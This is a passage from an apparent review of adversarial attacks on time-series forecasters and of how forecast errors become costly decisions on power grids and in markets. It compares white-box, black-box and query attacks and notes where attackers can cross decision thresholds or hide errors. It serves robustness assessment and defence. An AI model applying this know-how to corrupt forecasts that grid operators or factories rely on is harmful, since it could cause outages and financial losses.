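The damage done by attacks varies by orders of magnitude across published tests. Zhang and colleagues used a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model, and multiplied the error of Google's TimesFM by as much as 50. Su and colleagues also used white-box attacks and raised the error of iTransformer by 8 to 56%. Liu and colleagues could only query their models and raised TimeGPT's error by 2% on one dataset. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each team allowed the attacker to do, and from the exceptional fragility of one version of TimesFM.

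### Six foundation models under two attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models on eight public datasets covering electricity use, solar output, road traffic, weather, cloud computing, sales and births. Three were early versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos. The others were TimeMoE; UniTS, a model pretrained on several tasks; and TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model built for tables. Each model read 128 past values and, on most of the datasets, predicted the next 48.

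The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps, which works only on the four models with a usable gradient. The black-box attack was SimBA, which needs only queries and works on all six. The researchers ran each attack with 16 budgets, each pairing one of four caps on the size of a change with one of four caps on the share of readings changed (25 to 100% of the window, starting from the most recent).

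Their score is the rise in error divided by the error on clean data, so a score of 27 means the error under attack is 28 times the clean error. The table below converts the scores into these multiples, averaged over the 16 budgets.

| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, black-box | Solar, white-box | Solar, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 28.25 | 2.45 | 49.79 | 4.03 |
| TimeMoE | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 2.43 |
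| UniTS | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Moirai | 1.31 | 1.06 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| Chronos | n/a | 1.05 | n/a | 1.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | n/a | 1.53 | n/a | 2.64 |

PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by at least 15 on every dataset, and the other three models' errors by at most 2.7. TimesFM was among the most accurate of the six models on clean data, so an operator choosing by accuracy alone could easily have picked it.

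On clean electricity data, TimesFM's average error was about 27% of the average load. A 28-fold increase brings the error to more than seven times the load, so any plausibility check would reject the forecast. The black-box attack caused a smaller error, around two thirds of the load, but it is more worrying in practice because it didn't require the model's weights.

An attacker who wants a particular forecast would steer the model toward it rather than just make the output inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on TimesFM, using scaled, flipped or drifting versions of its own forecast as targets. PGD closed 58 to 80% of the gap between forecast and target, and SimBA closed 42 to 63%. Targets that changed only part of the forecast horizon were harder to reach. PGD closed 27 to 47% of the gap for these, and SimBA at most 19%.

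### Whether the changes were small

Zhang and colleagues call the changes that produced these results subtle. Whether that description is fair depends on their scaling rule, which caps each change at $\epsilon$ times the variance of the input window, with $\epsilon$ between 0.25 and 1.

A load that moves in a smooth daily wave between 400 and 600 MW has a standard deviation of about 71 MW and a variance of about 5,000 squared megawatts. Taken literally, the rule with $\epsilon = 1$ lets the attacker move each reading of this load by 5,000 MW.

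The researchers probably ran the attack on standardised data rather than on such raw values. On raw values, the attacker would have moved readings by ten times the load, and UniTS could hardly have kept its error within 20% of normal. PGD's fixed step of 0.05 also suits standardised data. The variance of such data is about 1, so the cap is 0.25 to 1 standard deviations, or 18 to 71 MW in the example.

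A change of 18 MW is 3.5% of the average load, and a simple range check would miss it. A change of 71 MW is 14% of the average load. An attacker could use it to shrink the daily swing from 200 MW to 58 MW by lowering the peaks and raising the troughs, and the result would be easy to notice. The published scores average over the whole range of budgets, so the 28-fold figure combines results from budgets that could plausibly escape notice with results from budgets that would erase most of the daily cycle.

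### What consistent changes can do

Su and colleagues gave their attacker a harder task. It could change each reading by at most 10% and had to make the same changes in every window. They trained four models: iTransformer, the convolutional TimesNet, the recurrent SegRNN, and FreTS, which is built from fully connected layers. Each model read 96 values and predicted the next 96. The datasets were ETT (temperatures and loads of power-grid transformers), the electricity use of several hundred customers, and the public road-traffic archive.

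The table gives the MSE before and after their strongest white-box attack.

| Model | ETT | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.398 → 0.431 (+8%) | 0.154 → 0.240 (+56%) | 0.412 → 0.459 (+11%) |
| TimesNet | 0.446 → 0.508 (+14%) | 0.259 → 0.322 (+24%) | 0.611 → 0.705 (+15%) |
| SegRNN | 0.377 → 0.416 (+11%) | 0.206 → 0.237 (+15%) | 0.694 → 0.722 (+4%) |
| FreTS | 0.411 → 0.454 (+10%) | 0.195 → 0.225 (+16%) | 0.564 → 0.613 (+8%) |

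The 56% rise in iTransformer's error on the electricity data moved it from clearly the best of the four models to slightly behind SegRNN and FreTS. Because iTransformer applies attention across series, the attacker may gain by altering many customers' readings at once. The number of series can't fully explain the rise, though, since the traffic archive has even more series and the error there rose by only 11%.

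The 56% figure also depended on the attack. On the same model and data, PGD produced 5% and the one-step gradient attack 9%. Someone who tested iTransformer with only those two attacks would have reported it as fairly robust.

In their transfer attacks, Su and colleagues computed the changes on one of the four models and applied them to the other three. MSE rose by an average of 6% on ETT, 8% on electricity and 2% on traffic. The rise was larger for some pairs of models, such as when changes computed on FreTS raised iTransformer's error on electricity by 17%, about a third of the increase from the white-box attack.

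Some attacks improved the forecasts. On the traffic data, all nine attacks computed on TimesNet lowered SegRNN's error, by 2.7 to 3.8%. SegRNN had the largest error on the unaltered traffic data, so changes aimed at TimesNet may have offset some of SegRNN's own mistakes. The comparisons also put the eight older attacks at a disadvantage. These attacks can change the same reading differently in different windows, so the researchers picked one of the conflicting changes at random, which removes much of the attack's effect.

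### When an attacker with less knowledge does more damage

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also use the model's gradient. If a black-box attack does more damage, the white-box search has therefore failed to find the most damaging input changes available to it.

TimeMoE is the clearest case of PGD understating a model's vulnerability. PGD raised its error by 4 to 81%, which makes it look like one of the most robust models that Zhang and colleagues tested. SimBA raised its error by 37 to 160% and did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets. On the weather data, its error rose by 4% under PGD and 41% under SimBA. These results fit the researchers' suspicion that the model's routing hides the gradient from PGD. The true worst case is at least as bad as the SimBA result and could be much worse, because SimBA is a fairly crude search.

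The small error increases reported for UniTS are more credible. Under SimBA, its error rose the least of the six models on every dataset, and PGD always did more damage than SimBA, as expected. PGD still multiplied its error by about 2.5 on the sales data. The researchers credit pretraining on several tasks, but they didn't compare UniTS with a version trained on forecasting alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

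The targeted tests also show problems with the attack. When PGD was used to move only the last quarter of the forecast, TimeMoE's forecast ended up nearly five times as far from the target as it had started, and UniTS's about seven times. Scores like these come from a search that overshoots and fails to keep its best result, so they are very weak evidence of how well the model resists a competent attack.

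A result from Su and colleagues has the same problem, although they don't discuss it. On ETT, iTransformer appears to be the least affected of their models, with an 8% rise in error under the white-box attack. But under the same cap, changes computed on SegRNN raised iTransformer's error by 10.6%, and changes computed on FreTS raised it by 9.9%. A white-box attack that works should raise error at least as much as a transfer attack, so iTransformer's advantage over the other designs on that dataset is mostly a failure of the attack.

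### Small changes against language models

Liu and colleagues limited each change to 2% of the dataset's mean and assumed an attacker who could only send queries. They tested eight models: Time-LLM, TimeGPT, iTransformer, TimesNet, and four versions of LLMTime, each using a different language model. Each model read 96 values and predicted 48. They also ran a control on every model with random noise of the same strength. The table gives the MSE with clean data, with noise and under attack for three of the models.

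| Dataset | LLMTime with GPT-4 | TimeGPT | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformers) | 0.071 / 0.076 / 0.083 | 0.059 / 0.059 / 0.060 | 0.071 / 0.072 / 0.075 |
| ETTh2 (electricity transformers) | 0.155 / 0.175 / 0.201 | 0.161 / 0.160 / 0.171 | 0.171 / 0.181 / 0.179 |
| Istanbul road traffic | 0.805 / 0.883 / 1.417 | 1.890 / 1.848 / 1.918 | 1.081 / 1.103 / 1.097 |
| Weather | 0.004 / 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.004 / 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.005 / 0.006 / 0.006 |
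| Exchange rates | 0.040 / 0.046 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.329 / 0.578 | 0.034 / 0.044 / 0.049 |

On ETTh1, the attack raised GPT-4's error by 17%, but noise alone accounted for 7%. The Istanbul data brought out much larger differences. GPT-4's error rose by 76% and that of Mistral, another language model, more than doubled, while TimeGPT and iTransformer barely moved. (The weather errors are so small that rounding makes their ratios useless.)

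The random-noise controls matter most for exchange rates. TimeGPT's error on these data more than doubled under attack, the largest rise in the study, but random noise alone raised it by 29%. A 2% change is large for this series because daily currency movements are usually well below that. A good exchange-rate forecast also stays close to the latest value, so it has to move when that value does.

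In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, noise increased the MSE more than the attack did. Three of those four involved iTransformer or TimesNet. This suggests that the attack's search is weak. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the attack adds a small random signal to the window, measures how the distance to the target changes, and divides that change by each element of the signal. The elements of the result either all have the same signs as those of the random signal or all have the opposite signs. The attacker then takes one full step in that direction, so the attack amounts to a random pattern with a well-chosen overall sign.

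In the earlier example of a linear forecaster with 96 weights, a random pattern of 20 MW changes typically moves the forecast by about 4 MW, a tenth of the 40 MW worst case. The small effects on TimeGPT and iTransformer are therefore best read as a minimum. An attacker with a few hundred queries could probably cause considerably larger ones.

### Why the results are so far apart

TimesFM is the largest single reason that the white-box attacks of Zhang and colleagues raised errors more than those in the other studies. On the remaining models, their attacks raised errors by 4 to 163%, a range that overlaps with the other studies' results. Zhang and colleagues also measured error by MAE, whereas Su and colleagues mainly compare MSE. If every error in a forecast grows 28-fold, the MSE grows almost 800-fold, so the TimesFM result would be even more extreme in MSE.

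Feng and colleagues provide a useful middle point. They ran untargeted attacks on PatchTST with a cap of 0.25 on normalised data, which equals the smallest size cap in the foundation-model study. PGD raised the MSE by 50% on ETTh1, and their own method raised it by 91% on ETTh2. (On ETTh1, plain PGD did more damage than the new method.)

The studies' caps look quite different once they apply to the same load, the daily wave between 400 and 600 MW.

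| Study | Largest change to a reading | Same change in every window? | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 to 71 MW, if standardised | No | 300 steps, or queries |
| Feng and colleagues | 18 MW | No | Up to 100 steps for their own method |
| Su and colleagues | 40 to 60 MW, or at most 10 MW | Yes | 10 steps |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 MW | No | One step, with queries |

The two entries for Su and colleagues depend on whether they applied the 10% cap before or after standardising the data. Applied to raw readings, the cap allows changes of 40 to 60 MW. Benchmark code usually standardises the data first, which makes the cap 10% of a reading's distance from the mean, or at most 10 MW at peak load and zero at average load. A cap that small would explain much of why the effects in their study were small.

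Whether an attack must change a reading the same way in every window matters at least as much. Su and colleagues measured this by attacking TimesNet on the traffic data with and without that requirement. When each window could have its own changes, PGD raised the MSE by 60% and the strongest attack raised it by 105%. When each reading could have only one change, PGD raised it by only 3%, and the attack designed for the requirement raised it by 15%. The 15% figure is relevant to an attacker who alters a stored record, while 105% is closer for one who can rewrite each window on its way to the model. A test that reports only one of these figures can overstate or understate the damage.

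Differences in search effort are harder to spot. Su and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, so a reading that starts at one limit can't reach the other in ten steps. The one-step attack, which jumps straight to the limit, did more damage than PGD in the unconstrained test (86% against 60%). PGD did worse only because it had too few steps. A ten-step attack that starts from the clean data also reached exactly 86%, which suggests that the signs of the gradient hardly changed along the way and that TimesNet behaves almost like a linear model within this budget.

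Anand and Pappas also found that an attack that used no gradients caused at least 33% more error in their state-space forecaster than PGD with a small step size. The name of an attack is therefore a poor guide to its strength. An assessor also needs to know the number of steps and the step size, and should check that adding steps no longer increases the error.

Dividing the attacked error by the clean error also distorts comparisons between models. On US births data, TimesFM's error under the SimBA attack was about 8% of the average value, against about 35% for TabPFN-TS. An operator who had to use the attacked forecast would much prefer TimesFM. Yet TimesFM seems more fragile when measured by the ratio, because SimBA multiplied its error by 4.2, from a clean error of only about 2%, and multiplied TabPFN-TS's by 3.5, from about 10%.

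### Whether transformers are more fragile than other designs

There is little evidence that attention itself makes a forecaster easier to attack. Su and colleagues found that attacks harmed iTransformer's forecasts the most on electricity data, but harmed those of the convolutional model TimesNet more on traffic data. Feng and colleagues found that the linear model DLinear was about as easy to steer as the transformer PatchTST.

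Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet. Their results support this for LLMTime, especially on the Istanbul data. But iTransformer and TimesNet were trained on the full datasets and LLMTime was not trained on them at all, so the difference could come from training as easily as from the language model. TimeGPT, which was also not trained on these datasets, held up well on three of the five.

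The broadest comparison of designs, *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on six datasets with realistic sensor and system failures rather than attacks. The failures were placed in the part of the input window that matters most for the forecast. Brief shocks with distorted timing raised typical errors by less than 20% in every model, and broken relationships between series had almost no effect. The serious damage came from faults that change the pattern of the data and remove readings during the transition, and from faults that spread a sensor's failure to related series.

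| Model | Clean MSE | Average error with faults, as a multiple of clean |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 513 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 272 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 263 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 197 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 106 |
| Autoformer, an older transformer | 0.822 | 48 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.733 | 1.07 |

Zhao and colleagues describe foundation models as the most accurate and the most fragile, but this result is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. When a forecast simply repeats the last value, its error also rises by a factor of 106, even though that rule has no learned weakness to exploit. The faults change the recent readings enormously, but forecasts are still scored against the original future values, so any model that follows its input will do badly.

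The LSTM withstands the attack because it responds so little to its input. Its internal signals are bounded, so extreme readings can't push its forecast far outside the range it learned. PatchTST's scaling, by contrast, passes a huge shift in the input through to the output. The LSTM's stability comes with an error on clean data that is 39% higher than iTransformer's, and the model would also miss a real shift as large as the one in the attack.

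But the scaling step can't explain why TimesFM was so fragile under PGD, because TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai use the same kind of scaling and were far less fragile. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation specific to TimesFM, so it is hard to predict which other models share the weakness.

The models' ranking in the fault tests also depends on the summary statistic. The foundation models are worst by average error, but by median rise in error, iTransformer ranks last of the 21 models and DLinear second to last. The worst case is easier to calculate for a linear model such as DLinear, but these results give no reason to expect it to be mild.

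### Longer inputs and larger models

Two studies found opposite effects of longer input windows on robustness to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the window from 128 to 512 values improved accuracy on clean data but increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Su and colleagues varied the window of SegRNN from 48 to 120 values on ETT and found that every attack became weaker as the window grew.

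The two tests differ in ways that could easily reverse the result. In the foundation-model test, the attacker could change half the window, so with the longer window the attacker could alter 256 readings instead of 64. The foundation models' weights were also fixed, while a model trained for a longer window can learn to rely less on each reading. When changes have to stay consistent across forecasts, a longer window also puts each reading in more forecasts, so one change has to meet more conflicting requirements. A fairer test would hold the number of altered readings constant, because an attacker who controls the last day of data gains nothing directly when the operator gives the model another month of history.

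The evidence on model size is even weaker. Larger versions of a foundation model tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, but the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the larger version's poor accuracy on clean data. If so, the same effect could explain the general trend, because larger models usually have smaller errors on clean data, which makes the same added error a larger relative increase. Model size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

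Attacks usually raised error proportionally more in short forecasts than in long ones, probably because long forecasts are less accurate to begin with. Moirai was an exception, with much greater damage on long forecasts.

### Foundation models released since

Most of the models in these tests are at least a generation older than those an operator would now consider. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* explains that Chronos-2 has an encoder-only design, unlike the first Chronos, and that TimesFM, which began as a model for single-value forecasts, now accepts longer inputs and produces quantile forecasts. Good or bad results for the first version of either model may not apply to later versions.

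Tests of accuracy have advanced faster than tests under attack. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and two newer models, TiRex and Sundial. For SPY, a fund that tracks large American companies, it reports errors of about 0.8% one step ahead for Chronos-2, TiRex and a simple random walk with drift. At 252 steps, the errors are 8.3% for TiRex, 8.6% for Chronos-2 and 9.7% for the random walk. These figures show how much the newer models gain on clean data, but not how they respond to altered data.

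The more recent *Detect, Repair and Audit*, published in November 2026, includes a test of TimesFM and Time-LLM under two black-box attacks on three electricity datasets. One is the attack of Liu and colleagues, and the other uses a generator originally built to produce realistic anomalies. The measure is relative squared error, which divides the squared changes by the squared deviations of the clean series from its mean, so replacing every reading with the mean would score 1.

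On two of the datasets, the query attack changed the input by about 2.5 on this scale, and the anomaly generator changed it by about 10. Even at 2.5, a typical change was one and a half times the standard deviation of the load. The query attack moved TimesFM's forecasts by 0.5 to 0.7 and Time-LLM's by 0.8 to 1.2. The generator moved TimesFM's by 1.1 to 1.3 and Time-LLM's by 5 to 10. TimesFM was the steadier model here, although it had been the most fragile under PGD.

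On the third dataset, the query attack moved TimesFM's forecasts by about 3,600 and Time-LLM's by 25. The input changes measured over 500,000, probably because some customers' demand is nearly constant, which makes the measure divide by almost zero. None of these figures describes a small, hidden change, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a careful attacker.

None of these attack tests includes Chronos-2. Its weights are public, so an operator can run PGD on it directly if the gradient is usable, and can also run a black-box attack to detect gradient masking. Chronos-2 also needs a test that none of the studies has tried on a foundation model, in which the attacker alters a covariate such as the weather forecast but not the load readings.

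## From a wrong forecast to a costly decision

Nearly all tests so far measure how far an attack moves a forecast or how much it adds to the average error. But a wrong forecast does harm only when someone acts on it, and the same error can cost one user nothing and another a great deal. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) uses the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 distinction between a forecast's quality, which measures such as MAE capture, and its value, which is what people gain by making decisions with it.

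Even without an attacker, a more accurate forecast may not lead to higher profits. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compares gains in accuracy with trading results in three electricity markets. On the European exchange EPEX, the accuracy of price forecasts had no apparent correlation with profit per trade. The correlation was clearer in the Iberian and New England markets, but only the most accurate methods there earned more than the benchmark.

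### Decision regret

Decision regret is the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of on the true outcome. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, define it in a form that amounts to

$$\text{regret} = C\big(a(\hat{y}),\, y\big) - C\big(a(y),\, y\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast, $y$ is the outcome, $a(\cdot)$ is the action that would be cheapest if the values in brackets were true, and $C$ is the cost of an action. Both terms are costs under the true outcome, so the regret is zero whenever the forecast leads to the cheapest action, however wrong the forecast is.

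*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. Suppose a forecast gives 60 minutes for the slowest route and is right about the others. Its MAE is 10 minutes, but the driver still takes the fastest route and loses no time. If the forecast instead gives 13 minutes for the fastest route, its MAE is only 1 minute, but the driver takes the 12-minute route and loses 2 minutes.

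### A reserve that runs out

Suppose demand in a certain hour will be 30,000 MW. The operator schedules enough power to meet the forecast and keeps another 1,500 MW in reserve. Without an attack, the forecast is 900 MW too low, so the operator uses 900 MW of the reserve and has 600 MW left. An attack that lowers the forecast by a further 600 MW (2% of demand) uses up the remaining reserve. An attack that lowers it by 1,200 MW (4%) leaves a shortage of 600 MW, and some customers lose power.

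To turn this into regret, assume that scheduled power costs \$50 per megawatt-hour, whether or not anyone uses it, and that power from the reserve costs \$200. Each megawatt-hour that customers need and don't get costs them \$10,000. (Keeping the reserve on standby costs the same in every case, so it drops out.)

| Size of the error | Shortage if the forecast is too low | Regret if too low | Regret if too high |
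|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW (no attack) | none | \$135,000 | \$45,000 |
| 1,500 MW (2% attack) | none | \$225,000 | \$75,000 |
| 2,100 MW (4% attack) | 600 MW | \$6,195,000 | \$105,000 |

The error grows by 600 MW with each row of the table. When the forecast is too low, the first increase adds \$90,000 to the cost and the second adds nearly \$6 million. At 2,100 MW, forecasting too low costs 59 times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount.

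The direction of the attack matters even more, because the ordinary forecast is already 900 MW too low. An attack that raises it by 1,200 MW makes it 300 MW too high and cuts the regret from \$135,000 to \$15,000.

Averaging over time hides the damage further. If the forecast is 900 MW too low in all 720 hours of a month and the 4% attack is used in one of them, the month's MAE rises from 900 to about 902 MW, a change that would probably go unnoticed. Even the average regret rises by only 6%. Mandi, Berden and colleagues therefore use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of hours, about seven of them, average regret rises from \$135,000 to about \$1 million.

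The prices in this example are invented, but real forecasting errors do have asymmetric costs. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021) lists the consequences of forecasting load too low: poor dispatch of power plants, purchases of expensive balancing power, and cutting off customers. In an IEEE competition analysed in *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022), forecasts that were too low also appeared to have a significant asymmetric effect on the final cost.

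The most accurate forecast can lead to a more costly decision than a less accurate one. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives an example in which power costs \$10 per megawatt-hour, unmet demand costs \$100 per megawatt-hour, and demand is equally likely to be 0 or 2 MWh. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 1 MWh, and acting on it costs \$60 on average. Acting on a forecast of 1.1 MWh costs \$56 on average, and always preparing for 2 MWh costs \$20.

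If each unit of shortfall costs $u$ and each unit of surplus costs $o$, the cheapest level to prepare for is the quantile that demand stays below with probability $u/(u+o)$. Here $o$ is \$10 and $u$ is \$90, since a unit of shortfall costs \$100 but saves the \$10 of producing it, so the probability is 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9. Some grid operators already bias their forecasts upward for this reason, which gives them some protection against an attack that lowers the forecast. For these operators, an assessor needs to know how far an attack can move the quantile they use, which a test of the central forecast doesn't measure.

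### When the smaller error costs more

A hypothetical factory must run for two of the next four hours and pays the market price for power. The true prices are \$40, \$60, \$80 and \$100, so it should run in the first two hours, at a total cost of \$100 for each megawatt it uses.

| Forecast prices | MAE | Hours chosen | Regret per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price \$50 too high: 90, 110, 130, 150 | \$50 | 1 and 2 | \$0 |
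| Mirrored around the mean: 100, 80, 60, 40 | \$40 | 3 and 4 | \$80 |
| Middle hours in the wrong order: 40, 72, 70, 100 | \$5.50 | 1 and 3 | \$20 |

The forecast with the largest error adds the same amount to every price. This does no harm, because the factory has to run for two hours regardless and the cheapest hours stay the same.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found the same effect in simulations of factories that shift production to cheap hours. They trained a convolutional network to forecast the next day's German electricity prices, attacked it with full knowledge of its weights, and used an optimiser to plan production from the altered forecasts. They compared an untargeted attack with one that steered the forecast towards its mirror image, with swings three times as large. The untargeted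 attack changed the forecast prices two to three times as much, but the mirror attack cost the factories more.

The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down. This is the easiest way to produce a large error, but one of the least harmful to these factories. An attack that aims to maximize MSE is therefore not necessarily the worst case, and a test built on MSE can miss more harmful attacks.

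Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, work out which parts of an error affect a decision. Their result covers problems with smoothly curved costs, and it holds as long as the same limits bind. The gradient of the regret is then $P_H e$, where $e$ is the forecast error and the matrix $P_H$ removes every part of it that can't change the decision. For example, take a factory that must use a fixed total amount of power and has an extra cost of $\tfrac{h}{2}z_t^2$ for using $z_t$ in hour $t$. Their formula then leads to

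$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{2h}\sum_t (e_t - \bar{e})^2$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over the day. MSE equals the variance of the errors plus $\bar{e}^2$, and this factory pays only for the variance.

Kortmann and Cramer found modest losses from changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations, which they judged a person might overlook. At that size, four simulated electrolysis plants kept 93 to 96% of what they had saved by shifting production. The largest loss was €40,900 in a month, for a 100 MW hydrogen plant that had been saving €896,000. With changes five times as large, the aluminium plant lost more than its entire saving and would have done better to run at a constant rate. In summer, an illustrative factory that they followed through the year still gained from shifting production even under the largest attack, because solar power gives the daily price curve a strong shape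 that was hard for the mirror attack to invert. In winter, the same attack wiped out almost all the factory's savings.

These results are reassuring for a factory, but they don't carry over to the reserve example. The price forecast affects only which schedule looks cheapest, so a factory with a bad forecast still makes its daily output but pays more for it. A grid operator with a bad demand forecast can run out of power. The mirror attack is also a simple rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed attack could do more damage.

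### How the consequences differ from a misclassified image

Forecast errors vary continuously, but the decisions based on forecasts have sharp boundaries, like those between an image classifier's labels. A small change in forecast travel times usually doesn't alter the chosen route, but near the switching point one more minute does. In the reserve example, harm grows slowly up to 1,500 MW and steeply after that. An attacker who knows where the threshold is only needs to change the forecast enough to cross it, which may take very little on a day when the ordinary forecast is already bad.

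A forecast also tends to inform more decisions than an image label does. A national load forecast can affect which power plants start, how much reserve the operator buys and what traders expect to pay. It can also be an input to other forecasting models. The price model in Kortmann and Cramer's study uses forecasts of load, wind and solar power as inputs, so an attack on any of those could affect factories whose own systems are secure. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) similarly traces how altered forecast inputs affect the plan for restoring power after an outage.

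Software can also make these decisions. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested language models that buy forecasts from time-series foundation models and then commit to an amount of capacity, in 1,251 electricity and cycle-hire cases. GPT-6 Astra spent 2.5% of its forecasting budget and did better than fixed policies. The language model also chooses how much history the forecaster reads, and therefore how much of any altered data reaches the forecaster.

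A large power plant can take hours to start, so operators have to commit before they know the outcome. How much a forecast error costs depends on whether they can still change course. If the operator in the 4% attack notices the error in time to start 600 MW of gas turbines at \$300 per megawatt-hour, the regret falls from \$6.2 million to \$375,000. An attack that leaves the first hours of the forecast nearly right, as in the electricity example of Dang-Nhu and colleagues, hides the error while it would still be cheap to correct.

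The biggest difference from image classification is probably that acting on a forecast can change the outcome. Mislabeling a photograph of a panda doesn't change what it shows, but if drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast, the jam may never form.

For example, suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes $20 + n/50$ minutes with $n$ drivers on it. With 500 on each, both take 30 minutes. An attacker raises the forecast for road A to 45 minutes, and 300 drivers switch to road B. Road A now takes 24 minutes and road B takes 36, so the average trip rises from 30 to 33.6 minutes. The forecast for road B, which the attacker did not change, turns out to be 6 minutes too low. The forecast for road A is 21 minutes too high, although the attacker raised it by only 15.

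The usual definition of regret compares two actions against one fixed outcome, so it doesn't cover this case, where the action affects the outcome. Each action has to be judged against the outcome it would produce, and past data rarely show what would have happened under a different action. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) develops training methods for problems where the decision influences what the model predicts. One of its tests is an electricity scheduling problem in which the decision includes when to update the forecast.

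Forecasting also has advantages over image recognition for defenders. The outcome arrives within hours or days, so an operator can compare every forecast with what happened, whereas nobody may ever check the label on a photograph. This check works only if the attacker doesn't also control the meter that records the outcome. A single attacked forecast can look like an ordinary error, but an attacker who keeps pushing forecasts in one direction leaves a pattern in the errors. Reserves, spare road capacity and limits on trades, which exist because ordinary forecasts are wrong, also absorb small attacks.

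Some image systems share many of these features. A car that steers by camera has to act at once, an error of half a degree is very different from one of twenty, and steering left can be much worse than steering right. The car's movement also changes what the camera sees next. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) cites earlier attacks on networks that predict a steering angle, where researchers judged success by how far the angle moved. The main contrast is therefore between a label that nobody acts on immediately and a number that drives an action, rather than between images and time series.

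### Models trained to make good decisions

If average error is a poor measure of harm, developers can train the forecaster on regret instead, an approach called decision-focused learning. During training, the model makes a forecast, an optimiser uses it to choose an action, and the model's weights are adjusted to reduce the regret of that action. But a small change in the forecast usually leaves the action unchanged, so the gradient of the regret is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute for the regret.

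Farhat tested whether models that ignore harmless errors are also harder to attack, using ten decision-focused methods and one ordinary model trained on MSE. One attack maximised the prediction error and the other maximised the regret, both with a single gradient step.

The clearest results came from a task built on Irish electricity market data, in which the model predicts a value for each of 48 half-hours and an optimiser picks the most valuable set within a capacity limit. The models with the lowest regret on clean data held up best against the attack on prediction error but worst against the attack on regret. Farhat attributes this to the models having learned which predictions lead to good decisions without learning the true values. Errors in the values therefore barely affect them, but an attack on the decision targets what they learned.

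On the other two tasks, choosing a portfolio and finding the shortest path across a game map, most models withstood both attacks fairly well. Their predictions there were also close to the true values. Farhat concludes that decision-focused models are most vulnerable when they reach good decisions through inaccurate predictions. An assessor can check for this by measuring both MAE and regret on clean data.

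However, the comparison is less reliable because Farhat computed the attack on regret from each method's own smooth substitute for regret. If that substitute is a poor guide to the real regret, the attack is weak and the model looks robust, much as TimeMoE did under PGD. This could explain why the models with the worst decisions seemed to resist the attack best. Farhat didn't run this attack on the ordinary model, because it has no such substitute, although an attacker could have borrowed one from another method. The study also tested only linear models and a convolutional network, so it gives no direct evidence about transformers.

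Standard decision-focused training offers little protection against corrupted inputs because it treats them as correct. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, point out that an optimiser can amplify even slight corruption in the data, since it selects whichever option looks best under the corrupted forecast. Their method trains the model against the worst input change within a set limit. It consistently outperformed the standard method in their experiments on a network flow problem, but their theory and models are limited to linear regression.

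In *E2E-AT*, Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) apply adversarial training to the whole chain from load forecast to generator schedule. At each training step, they search for the change to the forecaster's inputs that raises the final cost most, then adjust the forecaster to lower that cost. They also vary quantities that the forecaster doesn't predict, such as generators' production costs, because the values used in training may be out of date when the operator acts. A weight in the training objective sets the balance between ordinary performance and performance under attack.

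The framework can also compute the exact worst-case cost for some systems, which PGD can't do. The exact calculation requires a piecewise-linear network and a scheduling problem of a suitable form. Transformer attention uses softmax, which isn't piecewise linear, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to models such as PatchTST or Chronos-2.

Most research on decision-focused learning also leaves out the most dangerous part of the reserve example, which is that demand on a power grid determines whether a schedule is feasible. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues note that almost all the work they survey assumes that the forecast affects only the costs of the options and that the constraints are known in advance. A model that keeps scheduling costs low under attack may still produce a schedule that can't meet demand.

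## Power grids and electricity markets

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second. Large plants start slowly, so an operator decides a day ahead which ones to run, based on a forecast of demand. A false forecast does the most damage when the operator can't reverse those decisions in time.

### From a forecast to running power plants

The main choice is unit commitment, which settles which plants run in which hours. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, write it as an optimisation problem:

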